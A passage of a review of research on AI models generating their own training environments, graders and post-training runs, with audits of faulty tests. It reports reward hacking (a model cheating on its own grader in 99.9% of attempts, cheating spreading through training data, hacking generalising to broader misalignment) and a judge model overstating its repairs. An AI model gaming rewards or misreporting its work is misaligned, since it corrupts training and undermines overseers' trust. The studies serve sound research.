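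|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| Fixed mathematics problems | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| Hand-built environments | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| R-Zero | 47.8 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| EvoEnv | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which already reasoned well, got worse when trained on either kind of human-made material but improved when trained on its own. Shi and colleagues think the fixed material had become too easy. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the average training score under EvoEnv fell from 0.88 to 0.61 as the environments got harder, while accuracy on 50 unseen hand-built environments rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. With the fixed environments, the training score stayed roughly constant and accuracy remained near 72%. The flat training score suggests that this baseline wasn't getting the full benefit of RLVE's automatic difficulty adjustment.

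The average gain of 2.4 points on Qwen3-4B-Thinking is less certain than it appears in the table, because more than 60% of the total gain comes from three benchmarks that Shi and colleagues ran only once. The gain averaged 3.9 points on those three, compared with about 1.5 points on the five competition mathematics benchmarks, which they ran 16 times each. The three include the two tests least like the training tasks, the science questions of GPQA Diamond (65.2 to 70.2) and the programming problems of LiveCodeBench (59.0 to 63.2). GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so its gain is ten more correct answers. The evidence for transfer to distant subjects is therefore encouraging but limited.

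The experiment is good evidence that the skill needed can be low, since a model with 4 billion parameters can't do AI research. But much of the result depended on parts that people designed: the examples, the sequence of checks, the 30% target, the novelty measure and the training algorithm. When Shi and colleagues removed the reward for validity and difficulty, the average gain fell from 2.4 points to 0.5, and without the novelty reward it fell to 0.6. The environments also stay close to textbook algorithms, and 68% of them involve number theory. Like the subset-sum puzzle, many of them would be easy for a model that could run code.

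### Choosing the next stage of training

In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the model a smaller job that is easier to study. In their game, the model must plan routes for several agents across a grid so that they avoid holes and don't collide. An agent can wait a turn to let another pass. A program written by people generates the maps and works out the best routes.

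Training has three rounds of 4,000 maps, all with two agents. The first round uses random settings. After each round, the model that has just finished training receives a breakdown of its failures by map size and type, and its earlier settings and results. It then sets 24 numbers, three for each of the eight map sizes: the share of maps that are that size, the share of cells that are holes, and the share of maps on which an agent has to wait. The model can't change the rules, the scoring or the kind of task.

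The test used maps with three, four and five agents. The table gives the percentage of maps for which Qwen3-4B found valid routes:

| Who chose the settings | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Random settings, never changed | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| The original, untrained model | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| The model in training | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |

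The bottom two rows give the most direct evidence in any of these studies that training can make a model better at designing environments. They compare the same model as designer before and after training on the game, with everything else unchanged. At its first opportunity, the untrained version put all the maps at sizes from 3×3 to 6×6. The trained version kept every size, put most of the maps in the middle of the range and gave the largest size only 5% of them, then 3%.

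This result is limited because it comes from one game with adjustable settings, and the test differs from the training only in the number of agents. The prompt also mattered more than the designer. When Chen and colleagues added details of the training algorithm to it, the three-agent score fell from 51.7 to 38.8, which is below the result with random settings. They chose the final prompt from six versions by comparing results on the same test maps, which probably inflates the winning score somewhat. They also write that their model outperforms GPT and Gemini as environment designers, but in their results those models only solve the puzzles. They did not test whether a much stronger model would choose better settings.

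### Planting bugs in real software

Self-play on coding needs far more skill from the model that writes the environments. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Yuxiang Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter model breaks a real program and then learns to repair it. People supply existing code repositories with the necessary software installed. The model has to find out how to run each project's tests, write a script that reads the results, break the code, and delete or weaken the tests that would reveal the damage.

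Automatic checks then confirm that the tests passed before the change and that some fail after it. They also restore each altered file separately to make sure that its alteration contributes to the bug. In its repair role, the model receives the broken code and the tests that its other role removed, and it has to make those tests pass. If an attempt fails, the half-repaired code can become a new bug.

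The author's reward is −1 for an invalid bug, −0.8 if all or none of the repair attempts succeed, and otherwise 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share that succeed. This appears to favour bugs that are almost impossible to fix, but with eight attempts, such a bug usually gets no successes and earns the penalty. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the author's average reward is

$$1 - 1.8p - 1.8(1-p)^8$$

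which is highest when p is about 0.26. That is close to the 30% target in EvoEnv. At p = 0.05, the author loses about 0.28 on average.

After 150 training steps on 512 graphics processors, the model's score had risen by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 software problems. The noise in such evaluations is about 2 points. Wei and colleagues also trained the same model on the same repositories using bug descriptions and tests from people, and self-play scored higher throughout. Few studies make this comparison. Unlike the self-play tasks, the benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary English, but both involve bugs in software repositories.

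People's instructions affected the quality of the tasks here too. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the model ended up making trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Wei and colleagues got better results by telling it to remove large pieces of code or undo improvements recorded in the project's history.

### Whether the gains continue

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, repeated this kind of self-play over several rounds with another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. They started from 101 real software issues, and in each round the model planted bugs and tried to fix them. They also developed a version with a stronger teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When the student failed a task every time and the teacher could solve it reliably, the student first learned to imitate the teacher's solution. The table gives percentages of problems solved. TerminalBench 2.1 tests command-line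 work that didn't appear in training:

| Stage | Self-play alone, SWE-bench Pro | Self-play alone, TerminalBench | With teacher, SWE-bench Pro | With teacher, TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 11.0 | 27.7 | 11.0 |
| Round 0 | 28.2 | 11.8 | 28.5 | 13.8 |
| Round 1 | 28.6 | 12.7 | 30.2 | 16.0 |
| Round 2 | 29.1 | 13.1 | 31.7 | 17.2 |

Self-play alone added about half a point per round on SWE-bench Pro, with no sign of acceleration. Each round's gain is smaller than the variation between evaluations (1.1 to 1.3 points). Adding a teacher roughly tripled the total gain. But a company training the world's strongest model has no stronger teacher to use, so the columns without a teacher are the better guide to self-improvement at the frontier.

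Progress was slow because the student could learn nothing from 79% of the generated tasks that Liang and colleagues examined. They looked at 63 tasks, with four attempts at each. The student failed every attempt on 47 tasks and passed every attempt on three. The teacher solved 17 of the 47 at least once. The other 30 may have been faulty, or just too hard for both models.

The starting point probably explains much of the difference from the 10.4 points in Wei and colleagues' experiment. Their model had not yet had any reinforcement learning, whereas Qwen3-Coder had already trained extensively on software tasks. The researchers also used far more attempts and computing power than a small academic experiment is likely to have. But if the starting point is the main reason, self-play mostly brings a one-off gain that other training could also have provided.

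Gains can also stop because the model runs out of new tasks. *RemoteZero* (2026) describes a system that learns to find places in satellite images without labelled answers. Its accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, when it had almost stopped improving. It continued to improve when the researchers doubled the pool of questions at each stage instead of reusing a fixed one. The model didn't write these questions, so the result shows that new tasks help, but not that a model could write them. EvoEnv had accepted 840 environments by the end of its 100 steps, so it wasn't short of tasks, but nobody knows whether they would still have been useful after 1,000 steps.

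A model that also marks its own answers can become less accurate at marking as the problems get harder. *AERO* (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write reasoning problems over five rounds, and compared ways of guessing the correct answers without outside help. By the last round, when the problems were hardest, the answer that most of the model's attempts agreed on was correct only 35% of the time. A better method, which made the model correct its own reasoning, declined more slowly. EvoEnv avoids this problem by using a program to compute the answers, since a program stays accurate as the numbers get larger. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which covers 1,250 papers, similarly finds stronger self-improvement where the checks are stronger.

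The evidence on whether a model gets better at building environments is mixed. Chen and colleagues' trained model chose better settings than the original. In EvoEnv, the share of candidate environments that passed the solving test rose from 42% in the first ten steps to 63% in the last ten. But the increase mostly shows that the model learned to meet the requirements, and Shi and colleagues didn't test whether later environments taught it more than early ones.

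Other results suggest that training the model that writes the tasks matters less than choosing tasks that suit the learner. When Zhao and colleagues stopped rewarding their model for writing good puzzles and trained it only on solving them, the final score fell by just 1.4 points. Wei and colleagues found almost no benefit from telling the model that wrote bugs how often they were fixed. In both experiments, the task-writing model still changed as it learned to solve tasks. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) instead used a frozen model to write and alter tasks, with a selection rule that favoured those suited to the current learner. The learner did about as well as with R-Zero, which also trains the task-writing model, in less than half the training time. Switching to a frozen task-writing model available only through a commercial API improved the learner further.

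If a frozen author does as well as one in training, the author's improvement contributes little, and the loop has no obvious way to speed up. But the benefit from the commercial model, which was presumably stronger, suggests that a better author does help. The gains in these experiments may be too small to make a model a noticeably better author. A direct test would take checkpoints from several stages of a long run, have each write the same number of environments, and train identical copies of one model on each set.

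Running the loop for longer could also make it work less well. Wei and colleagues argue in an appendix that a clever enough author would eventually find ways to earn its reward without teaching the learner anything. It could write a test that fails at random about three-quarters of the time, which would keep the success rate close to the ideal whatever the learner did. Banning random tests wouldn't prevent this, because the author could get the same effect with code too tangled for the learner to understand. An author with fewer options could keep making one kind of task harder, such as multiplying ever longer numbers, so that the learner never masters it or learns anything else.

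They therefore recommend basing the tasks on large, varied collections of real code and keeping the model that writes them close to its original instructions. The tasks then stay useful, but the model can improve less through self-play.

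## Audits of machine-written tasks and graders

Most of the pipelines described so far discard tasks that fail automatic checks, but some faults get through. Several groups have examined finished tasks and graders to count the remaining faults and find out how these affect training.

### Two kinds of grader error

A grader can pass a wrong answer (a false pass) or fail a right one (a false rejection). On hard tasks, false passes harm training more. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task and 50 are right. If the grader passes all 50 and also 5% of the 950 wrong ones, it rewards about 47 wrong attempts, so about half of all rewarded attempts are wrong. If it instead fails 5% of the right attempts and passes no wrong ones, it rewards 47 or 48 attempts, all of them right. Training is slightly less efficient but still pushes the model in the right direction.

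On easier tasks, the same 5% rate of false passes does little harm:

| Share of attempts that are right | Right attempts rewarded | Wrong attempts rewarded | Share of rewards that go to wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 17% |
| 5% | 50 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 10 | 49.5 | 83% |

If $p$ is the share of attempts that are right, $f$ the rate of false passes and $n$ the rate of false rejections, the share of rewards that go to wrong attempts is

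$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + (1-n)p}$$

When half the rewards go to wrong attempts, the effect on training depends on which wrong attempts pass. If the grader errs at random, a right attempt still earns the reward every time and a wrong one only one time in 20, so training mostly favours right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, calculates that random errors shrink the learning signal by a factor $J = 1 - f - n$, where $f$ is the share of wrong attempts that pass and $n$ is the share of right attempts that fail. In the example, $J$ is 0.95. But if the 5% of wrong attempts that pass all use the same shortcut, that shortcut earns the reward as reliably as a real solution does, and training makes it more common.

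### Graders that models write

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write graders for 222 tasks, such as repairing code or handling a bank customer's request. Each model received the instructions and environment that a solver would get. They then ran the graders on 4,993 hidden solutions, including alternative correct answers, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool a grader.

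The researchers labeled each solution from the task's requirements before running anything, then checked that the source benchmark's grader agreed. This screening also exposed faults in the benchmarks. They dropped 45 of the original 267 tasks, 35 of them because a program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

The models' graders rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the wrong solutions, but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the right ones. Most of the false rejections came from graders that rejected every solution to their task. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, wrote a list of permitted operations that omitted a harmless lookup the rules allowed, so its grader rejected all nine valid solutions. The model's own trial solution didn't use the lookup, and the model submitted the grader without ever getting a valid solution to pass.

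A pipeline can catch a grader that rejects everything by running it on one known right solution, as LegoEnv does, but this check doesn't catch graders that pass wrong solutions. GPT-6 Astra's graders accepted 67.4% of right solutions and passed 5.4% of wrong ones. In a separate batch, about 70 of its 222 graders rejected everything. If the same share did so in the main results, the remaining graders would accept about 98% of right solutions and pass about 8% of wrong ones. On a task where 5% of attempts are right, about 60% of the rewards would then go to wrong attempts. This is a rough estimate, and it could be too high if a trained model's ordinary mistakes are easier to reject than the benchmark's deliberately tricky wrong solutions.

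In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, write extra tests to catch wrong fixes that a benchmark's tests had let through. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) wrongly rejected the project's own accepted fix. The tests covered only a handful of tasks, but the result is hard to dispute because they were run against the real fix. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that model-written tests also miss bugs in human-written code far more often than bugs in model-written code.

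Judge models that read an answer tend to make the opposite error and pass wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report one comparison on 500 mathematics problems, in which a checker with fixed rules failed 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language model failed 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. When a model that writes graders moves from mathematics to subjects without exact answers, it therefore often has to accept graders that pass more wrong answers, which is the error that does most harm on hard tasks.

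### Tests that people wrote

Human-written graders are often flawed. In 2026 OpenAI examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose these tasks because models often failed them, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably lower. In a second audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in the harder SWE-bench Pro are broken.

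*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar faults in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks whose tests come from real code changes. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each test and looked for requirements that the task description never mentioned. When either model flagged a possible fault, the models wrote an alternative fix that followed the description and ran the tests on it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected such a fix. One test, for example, required a warning message to have exact wording that the description didn't give.

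These faults were most common in tasks that looked hardest. In one sample, 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Some failures in the earlier experiments may therefore reflect faulty tests. If SWE-growth's tasks resemble SWE-Gym's, many of the tasks that neither the student nor its teacher could solve were probably broken.

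False passes were also common. The 9-billion-parameter model produced 1,854 different fixes that passed the tests, and at least 26.1% of them were wrong. Zhang and colleagues counted a fix as wrong only if both large models classified it as wrong and a program showed that it had broken something that worked before.

Repairing such tasks takes a manageable amount of labour. An automated audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) flagged 387 of that benchmark's 731 tasks for engineers to revise. According to Rajan, the engineers eventually repaired or retired 480 tasks in 404 hours, or about 50 minutes each. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to get wrong fixes past the tests of 100 revised tasks, and it succeeded on 23.

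The share of tasks whose tests pass a wrong fix also depends on which model attempts them. On 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 produced a fix that passed the tests but behaved differently from the real one. The newer Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Some of those fixes may be valid alternatives. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the figures are 8.2% and 21.8%. Tests that are good enough for one model may therefore be too weak for its successor.

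### AutoGym and cosmetic difficulty

A task with a sound grader can also teach a model nothing because it is too easy. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) argues that when a model writes a task in one go, much of the difficulty is cosmetic, because the wording is convoluted but models of similar ability still solve it. Writing the question first also causes trouble, because the model must then work out whether the question has an answer and what that answer is.

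AutoGym, which the three developed at Amazon, reverses the order. A model first writes a blueprint that specifies the steps to the answer, the data needed and the criteria for success. In one example, a manager asks whether the company's Asia-Pacific suppliers are "hitting the mark" this quarter. The blueprint's steps are to select the relevant deliveries, compute the share that arrived on time, find the company's target in a table of policies, and compare the two.

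The blueprint also specifies traps. The policy table contains an 85% target for a different measure, and the delivery log returns only 50 rows at a time although 96 are relevant. The pipeline then builds the database and follows the blueprint to compute the answer from it. In this case, 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25%) arrived on time, against a target of 90%, and the grader checks these values. As with the subset-sum puzzle, the author doesn't have to solve the task, because the answer was built into it.

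Noronha and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write two sets of office tasks. For the second set, they raised the settings that control the number of reasoning steps, the vagueness of the request and the number of traps. Two models attempted every task eight times. In the table, a hard task has an average score below 0.3 and an easy one a score of at least 0.8:

| Source of the tasks | Opus 4.6: hard | Opus 4.6: medium | Opus 4.6: easy | gpt-oss-120b: hard | gpt-oss-120b: medium | gpt-oss-120b: easy |
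|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Agent World Model | 4.0% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 9.0% | 13.0% | 78.0% |
| AutoGym, lower settings | 10.0% | 34.7% | 55.3% | 33.4% | 40.5% | 26.1% |
| AutoGym, higher settings | 39.0% | 10.0% | 51.0% | 70.0% | 17.0% | 13.0% |

Sonnet 4.6 is less capable than Opus 4.6, so this is further evidence that a weaker model can write tasks that a stronger one often fails. The tasks from Agent World Model, the pipeline that starts from website names, were easy even for the weaker solver. That fits the criticism, although the comparison doesn't show that their wording was convoluted.

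Whether AutoGym's own difficulty is genuine depends partly on what counts as genuine. Handling vague requests is a useful skill for an assistant, but vagueness is also the simplest way to make a task harder, as Turing's calendar tasks showed. The AutoGym researchers raised all three settings together, so their results don't show how much of the extra difficulty came from wording.

Before repair, about 200 of the 350 tasks written at the higher settings (57%) were hard for Opus 4.6. After the developers made three rounds of repairs and removed 70 tasks that were still faulty, only about 109 hard tasks were left. Nearly half of the apparent difficulty had come from broken data, answers or graders. People then inspected every remaining task. The developers estimate that generating a task costs $2 to $5, compared with $500 to $1,000 for one written by an expert, but the lower figure excludes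 the cost of that inspection.

The evidence from training is limited. Noronha and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on 600 AutoGym instruction-following tasks. Its training reward rose steadily over 500 steps, but they report no results on a held-out benchmark.

### What faulty graders do to the trained model

False passes don't always matter much. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 small programming tasks. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from about 105 tests per task. Zhang repeated the experiment five times and chose the main analysis in advance.

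The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. The model trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher on held-out tasks, and the analysis ruled out a gap larger than 0.75 points. About half of the false passes were real bugs, and the rest came from disagreements between the two sets of tests. The untrained model already produced the wrong programs, and they didn't become more common during 400 training steps. The models were small and the training runs were short, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models trained long enough to search for weaknesses in the tests.

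Zhang and colleagues found that false rejections can do more damage than expected from the calculation at the start of this section. They trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 original SWE-Gym tasks and another on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. The copy trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on held-out problems from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over three runs. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved did not produce such a gain.

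Those tasks had mostly contributed nothing to training. The audited set may have done better because a correct fix could pass the tests for its hardest tasks, so the model learned from them more often. Or it may have done better because it lacked the flawed tasks that the model sometimes passed, which supplied about a fifth of the groups the model learned from in the original set. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the task with the warning message shows how a faulty test can mislead training. The reward favoured attempts that happened to reproduce the original sentence over equally good fixes that phrased it differently. Adding tests to catch false passes made no detectable difference, but the new tests caught only a quarter of them. The tasks were also fairly easy for the model, which succeeded in about half of its attempts before training.

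Grader errors do much more harm when a model can discover a false pass and repeat it. In an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, the grader wrongly passed any answer that contained a particular word. The trained model ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader. By contrast, when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, which the model couldn't exploit, it still reached 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards.

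Environments that let a model alter its own grader are especially risky. In one such experiment by Wu and Tang, a small model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating can also pass from one model to another through training data. They first trained six models to imitate recorded attempts, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six then began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. This matters when one model produces training examples for the next, because a few bad examples are easy to overlook in a large collection.

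Rajan found wrong solutions in data that developers had used to train real coding agents. In one public set, every recorded attempt had passed its tests. Rajan ran 873 of these attempts beside the correct fixes, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the attempts wrong. With a second reviewer's verdicts, the range was 6.4% to 10.5%, but no person checked the verdicts. In a newer set from NVIDIA, the reviewers found 2.3% of 384 attempts wrong. These rates are far below the one-half in the worked example, but they include only the errors that the reviewers caught.

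The harm can spread beyond the training tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack rewards in production coding environments became more broadly misaligned, acting against their developers' intentions in other situations too. Such a model could be more dangerous than its predecessor without being better at research. The faulty tests in Chuyifei Zhang's experiment rewarded honest-looking mistakes, and nobody knows whether those have the same effect. A correct reward does not necessarily remove the problem either. Zhang cites work by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which cheating fell to 3% under a correct reward, but the model kept the ability to cheat.

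### Recognising a bad environment

Generating environments has become easy, so the scarcer skill may be telling good ones from bad ones. The strongest models can do much of this by reading them. In the SWE-Gym audit, Claude's first reading of the tests agreed with the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's on 95%. These figures are somewhat circular because the same models helped to reach the final verdicts, so two of the researchers checked a sample without AI help. Both found an unstated requirement in 33 of the 45 cases where the models had found a fault. Among 30 tests that the models had cleared, one researcher objected to three and the other to one.

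Models do worse at predicting whether a repair will work. In Rajan's study, a model judged whether each new test would catch the wrong fix it targeted. Rajan could check 61 of the favourable verdicts by running the code, and 30 were wrong. In one trial, the judge reported that it had repaired seven of eight tasks, but only one repair worked. Running each test on both the correct fix and the wrong one removes most of the need for judgement and requires few resources. In a later audit, Rajan's pipeline produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

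These methods need a correct solution to compare against. People have already written one for real software, but an author model working at the edge of its ability may have to supply its own. It can plant an answer, as AutoGym does, though any misunderstanding of the task then affects both the answer and the grader. Yin and colleagues saw this happen when models tested their graders only on solutions built on the same mistaken assumptions as the graders.

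Judging without a reference also gets harder as the trained model improves. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model that graded answers without a reference solution caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A model that trains its successor is in the same position, which suggests that it could become unable to recognise bad training signals while it can still write new tasks.

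One way to compensate is to do a short training run in each new environment and look closely at how the model's behaviour changes, as Brown recommends. Judge models can often recognise a hack in a finished attempt, but Brown leaves it to human experts to decide whether the resulting behaviour is what they wanted. None of these audits measured how many bad environments such short runs would catch.

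## Tests of agents that direct training and research

Besides writing tasks and graders, machine learning research involves deciding what to train and how, running experiments, and judging what the results mean. The objection to the inability argument is strongest if models are much worse at this wider work than at writing tasks and graders. Researchers have tested agents on work ranging from training a model on one specified task to answering an open research question.

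### Counting stars

In July 2026 NVIDIA published a walkthrough in which a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, wrote an environment and then trained a model on it, using one GPU. The agent first spent up to an hour installing the software and getting a small training run to finish. A person then told it to build an environment called "star count", using an existing environment about clicking on circles as a reference. The program Codex wrote draws stars on canvases of different sizes. The model must count the stars of each colour, and the correct answer is known because the program placed them.

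Codex's second instruction was to train Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a 2-billion-parameter model that can interpret images, to high accuracy within five hours. Accuracy rose from 25.0% to 96.9%.

The person's instructions gave the agent the idea, the reference, the model, the time limit and the training method, although NVIDIA credits the agent with conceiving the environment. The model was trained to imitate correct answers, not with reinforcement learning. The 96.9% is its accuracy on the star-counting task, so it doesn't show whether the model got better at counting cars in a photograph. In the demonstration, GPT-5.5 did all the engineering needed to get from a one-sentence request to a trained model.

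### Ten hours on one graphics processor

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do it alone. Each agent gets internet access and ten hours on one H100 graphics processor to improve one of four small base models on one of seven benchmarks. It has to find its own training data and write its own code.

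In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It collected about 203,000 examples and started training, but training hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and supplied a missing file that had stopped the model from loading. The model then scored 28.7%, up from an initial 0%, and a last round on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. An experienced engineer would probably have estimated the training time before starting.

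The table shows how the scores have changed since Rank and colleagues published theirs in March 2026. The Claude Opus 4.6 scores are theirs. Those for GPT-5.6 Sol and TrainExplorer come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which introduces a system of that name for this benchmark, running on the open model GLM-5.2. The last column gives the scores of the versions that the base models' own developers released. All figures are percentages averaged over the four models:

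| Benchmark | No training | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
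| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

The weights are inversely proportional to the gap between the first and last columns, so the average can be read as the share of the gap that an agent closes. Opus 4.6 closed 36% of it, GPT-5.6 Sol 66% and TrainExplorer 72%. Some of this gain is easy to get, because putting a few worked examples in the prompt closes 24% with no training.

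The human teams built general-purpose assistants, often with thousands of hours of computing, while the agents had ten hours to train a model for a single benchmark. That focus probably explains why agents outperform the human teams on function calling, which mostly requires output in a precise format. On competition mathematics, even the best agents close less than 40% of the gap, and on creative writing they close about half.

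Scoring choices can also distort comparisons with human teams. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours post-training a 4-billion-parameter model without research advice from people. Two of the released models used for comparison often ran out of tokens before answering, so the researchers added a second measurement with a higher token limit.

### Good at running experiments, worse at choosing them

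*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analysed 1,338 attempts at these benchmarks. The agents completed the whole process, averaging about four training runs and 14 evaluations per attempt, and improved on the base model on all seven benchmarks. The paper concludes that execution has little room for improvement and is not the main constraint.

One possible weakness is the choice of strategy. According to *TrainExplorer*, agents tend to pick a familiar method at the start and then adjust only its settings. They also change several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped. The TrainExplorer system gives its agents a library of over 300 research papers to choose strategies from, and lets them change only one component per experiment. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 in ordinary Claude Code and 39.0 in TrainExplorer. It switched strategy 9.5% of the time in Claude Code and 37.5%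 of the time in TrainExplorer.

Those human-designed rules improved results by more than the difference between some generations of models. An even larger gain came from ANDES, a system that helps an agent generate training data. In Rank and colleagues' tests, GLM-4.7 scored 7.5, the same as with no training, but 33.4 with ANDES. The two set-ups differed in other ways, so ANDES may not account for the whole gain. Still, the result suggests that a model that is poor at directing training can do well once it has a good way to produce training data.

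Agents still seem to need a minimum level of ability. *AutoTrainess* (2026), which gives agents structured procedures for post-training, tried smaller agent models such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and found their performance subpar. By contrast, EvoEnv's 4-billion-parameter models wrote environments that improved their own scores. The two studies differed in their tasks and human help, but the comparison supports the view that writing simple training tasks takes a less capable model than running a whole training project.

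Agents can also finish a project without noticing that it failed. Ding and Zhan (2026), in *Trains but Doesn't Learn*, tested agents in the role of an engineer training a model for a customer. In the main hidden failure, the training error fell and every indicator looked healthy, but the finished model was no better than the original. A separate acceptance test caught all such runs. An agent working on its successor would need a similar test.

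The two skills may not stay separate, because a better supply of training tasks could make models better at directing training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) builds many post-training tasks and records agents' attempts at them, so that a model can learn post-training from the recordings.

### Learning to predict which changes will help

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3.8-27B to choose experiments. The model receives a description of a small language model, its standard training recipe and the results of earlier experiments, then suggests one change to the architecture, training objective or optimisation method. A stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, writes the code for the change. The proposal's gain is how much it lowers the small model's prediction error. If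 the standard recipe ends with an error of 1.100 bits per byte of text and the changed one ends with 1.083, the gain is 0.017.

Measuring every gain would cost too much. Training one model with 486 million parameters takes about 45 hours on a B200 graphics processor. Reinforcement learning with 100 updates, 32 situations per update and eight proposals per situation would need 25,600 of these training runs. They would take about 1.15 million processor-hours and cost more than $16 million.

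Lin and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-6 Sol, predict how much each new proposal would help, with the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt. The proposer's reward was the predicted gain, scaled to make different tasks comparable, with a bonus for less common ideas. Invalid proposals and repeats of earlier ones scored badly.

A proposer trained this way will drift towards whatever the predictor overrates. The researchers stopped training three times, ran the proposals that the predictor rated highest (200 experiments in total), and added the results to the predictor's prompt. For a model family called NanoChat, the predictor expected one change to the optimiser to help, but it did harm. Without the corrections, that change's share of the NanoChat proposals grew from 30% to 79%. After the first correction, it fell to 8%.

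The corrections also kept the predictor usable, and it picked the better of two proposals 61% to 69% of the time. Without them, its accuracy fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than chance.

Lin and colleagues ran the final proposals for real, on tasks that training hadn't used. The table shows the average gain in thousandths of a bit per byte for models that write text in order, as ordinary chatbots do:

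| Proposer | Average gain | Proposals that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 real results in its prompt | 4.0 | 41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 real results in its prompt | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on predicted gains | 17.1 | 39% |

The trained proposer's average is nearly three times that of GPT-6 Sol with the 300 results. It did better in only about 52% of the 60 test situations, but it won by wider margins. It also did best on a second type of model, which generates text by gradual refinement, and on Qwen3 models when its training had excluded the whole Qwen3 family.

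GPT-6 Sol supplied the rewards that trained a smaller model, which then made better research proposals than GPT-6 Sol did. So judging research ideas with some real results available may be easier than coming up with them, which would be another case of solve-verify asymmetry. If this holds more widely, writing training signal could be a way to acquire research judgement. But the experiment covers only single changes to small models' training recipes. People designed the reward scheme, and the proposer never had to plan a series of experiments or choose a question.

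### Research with a score to improve

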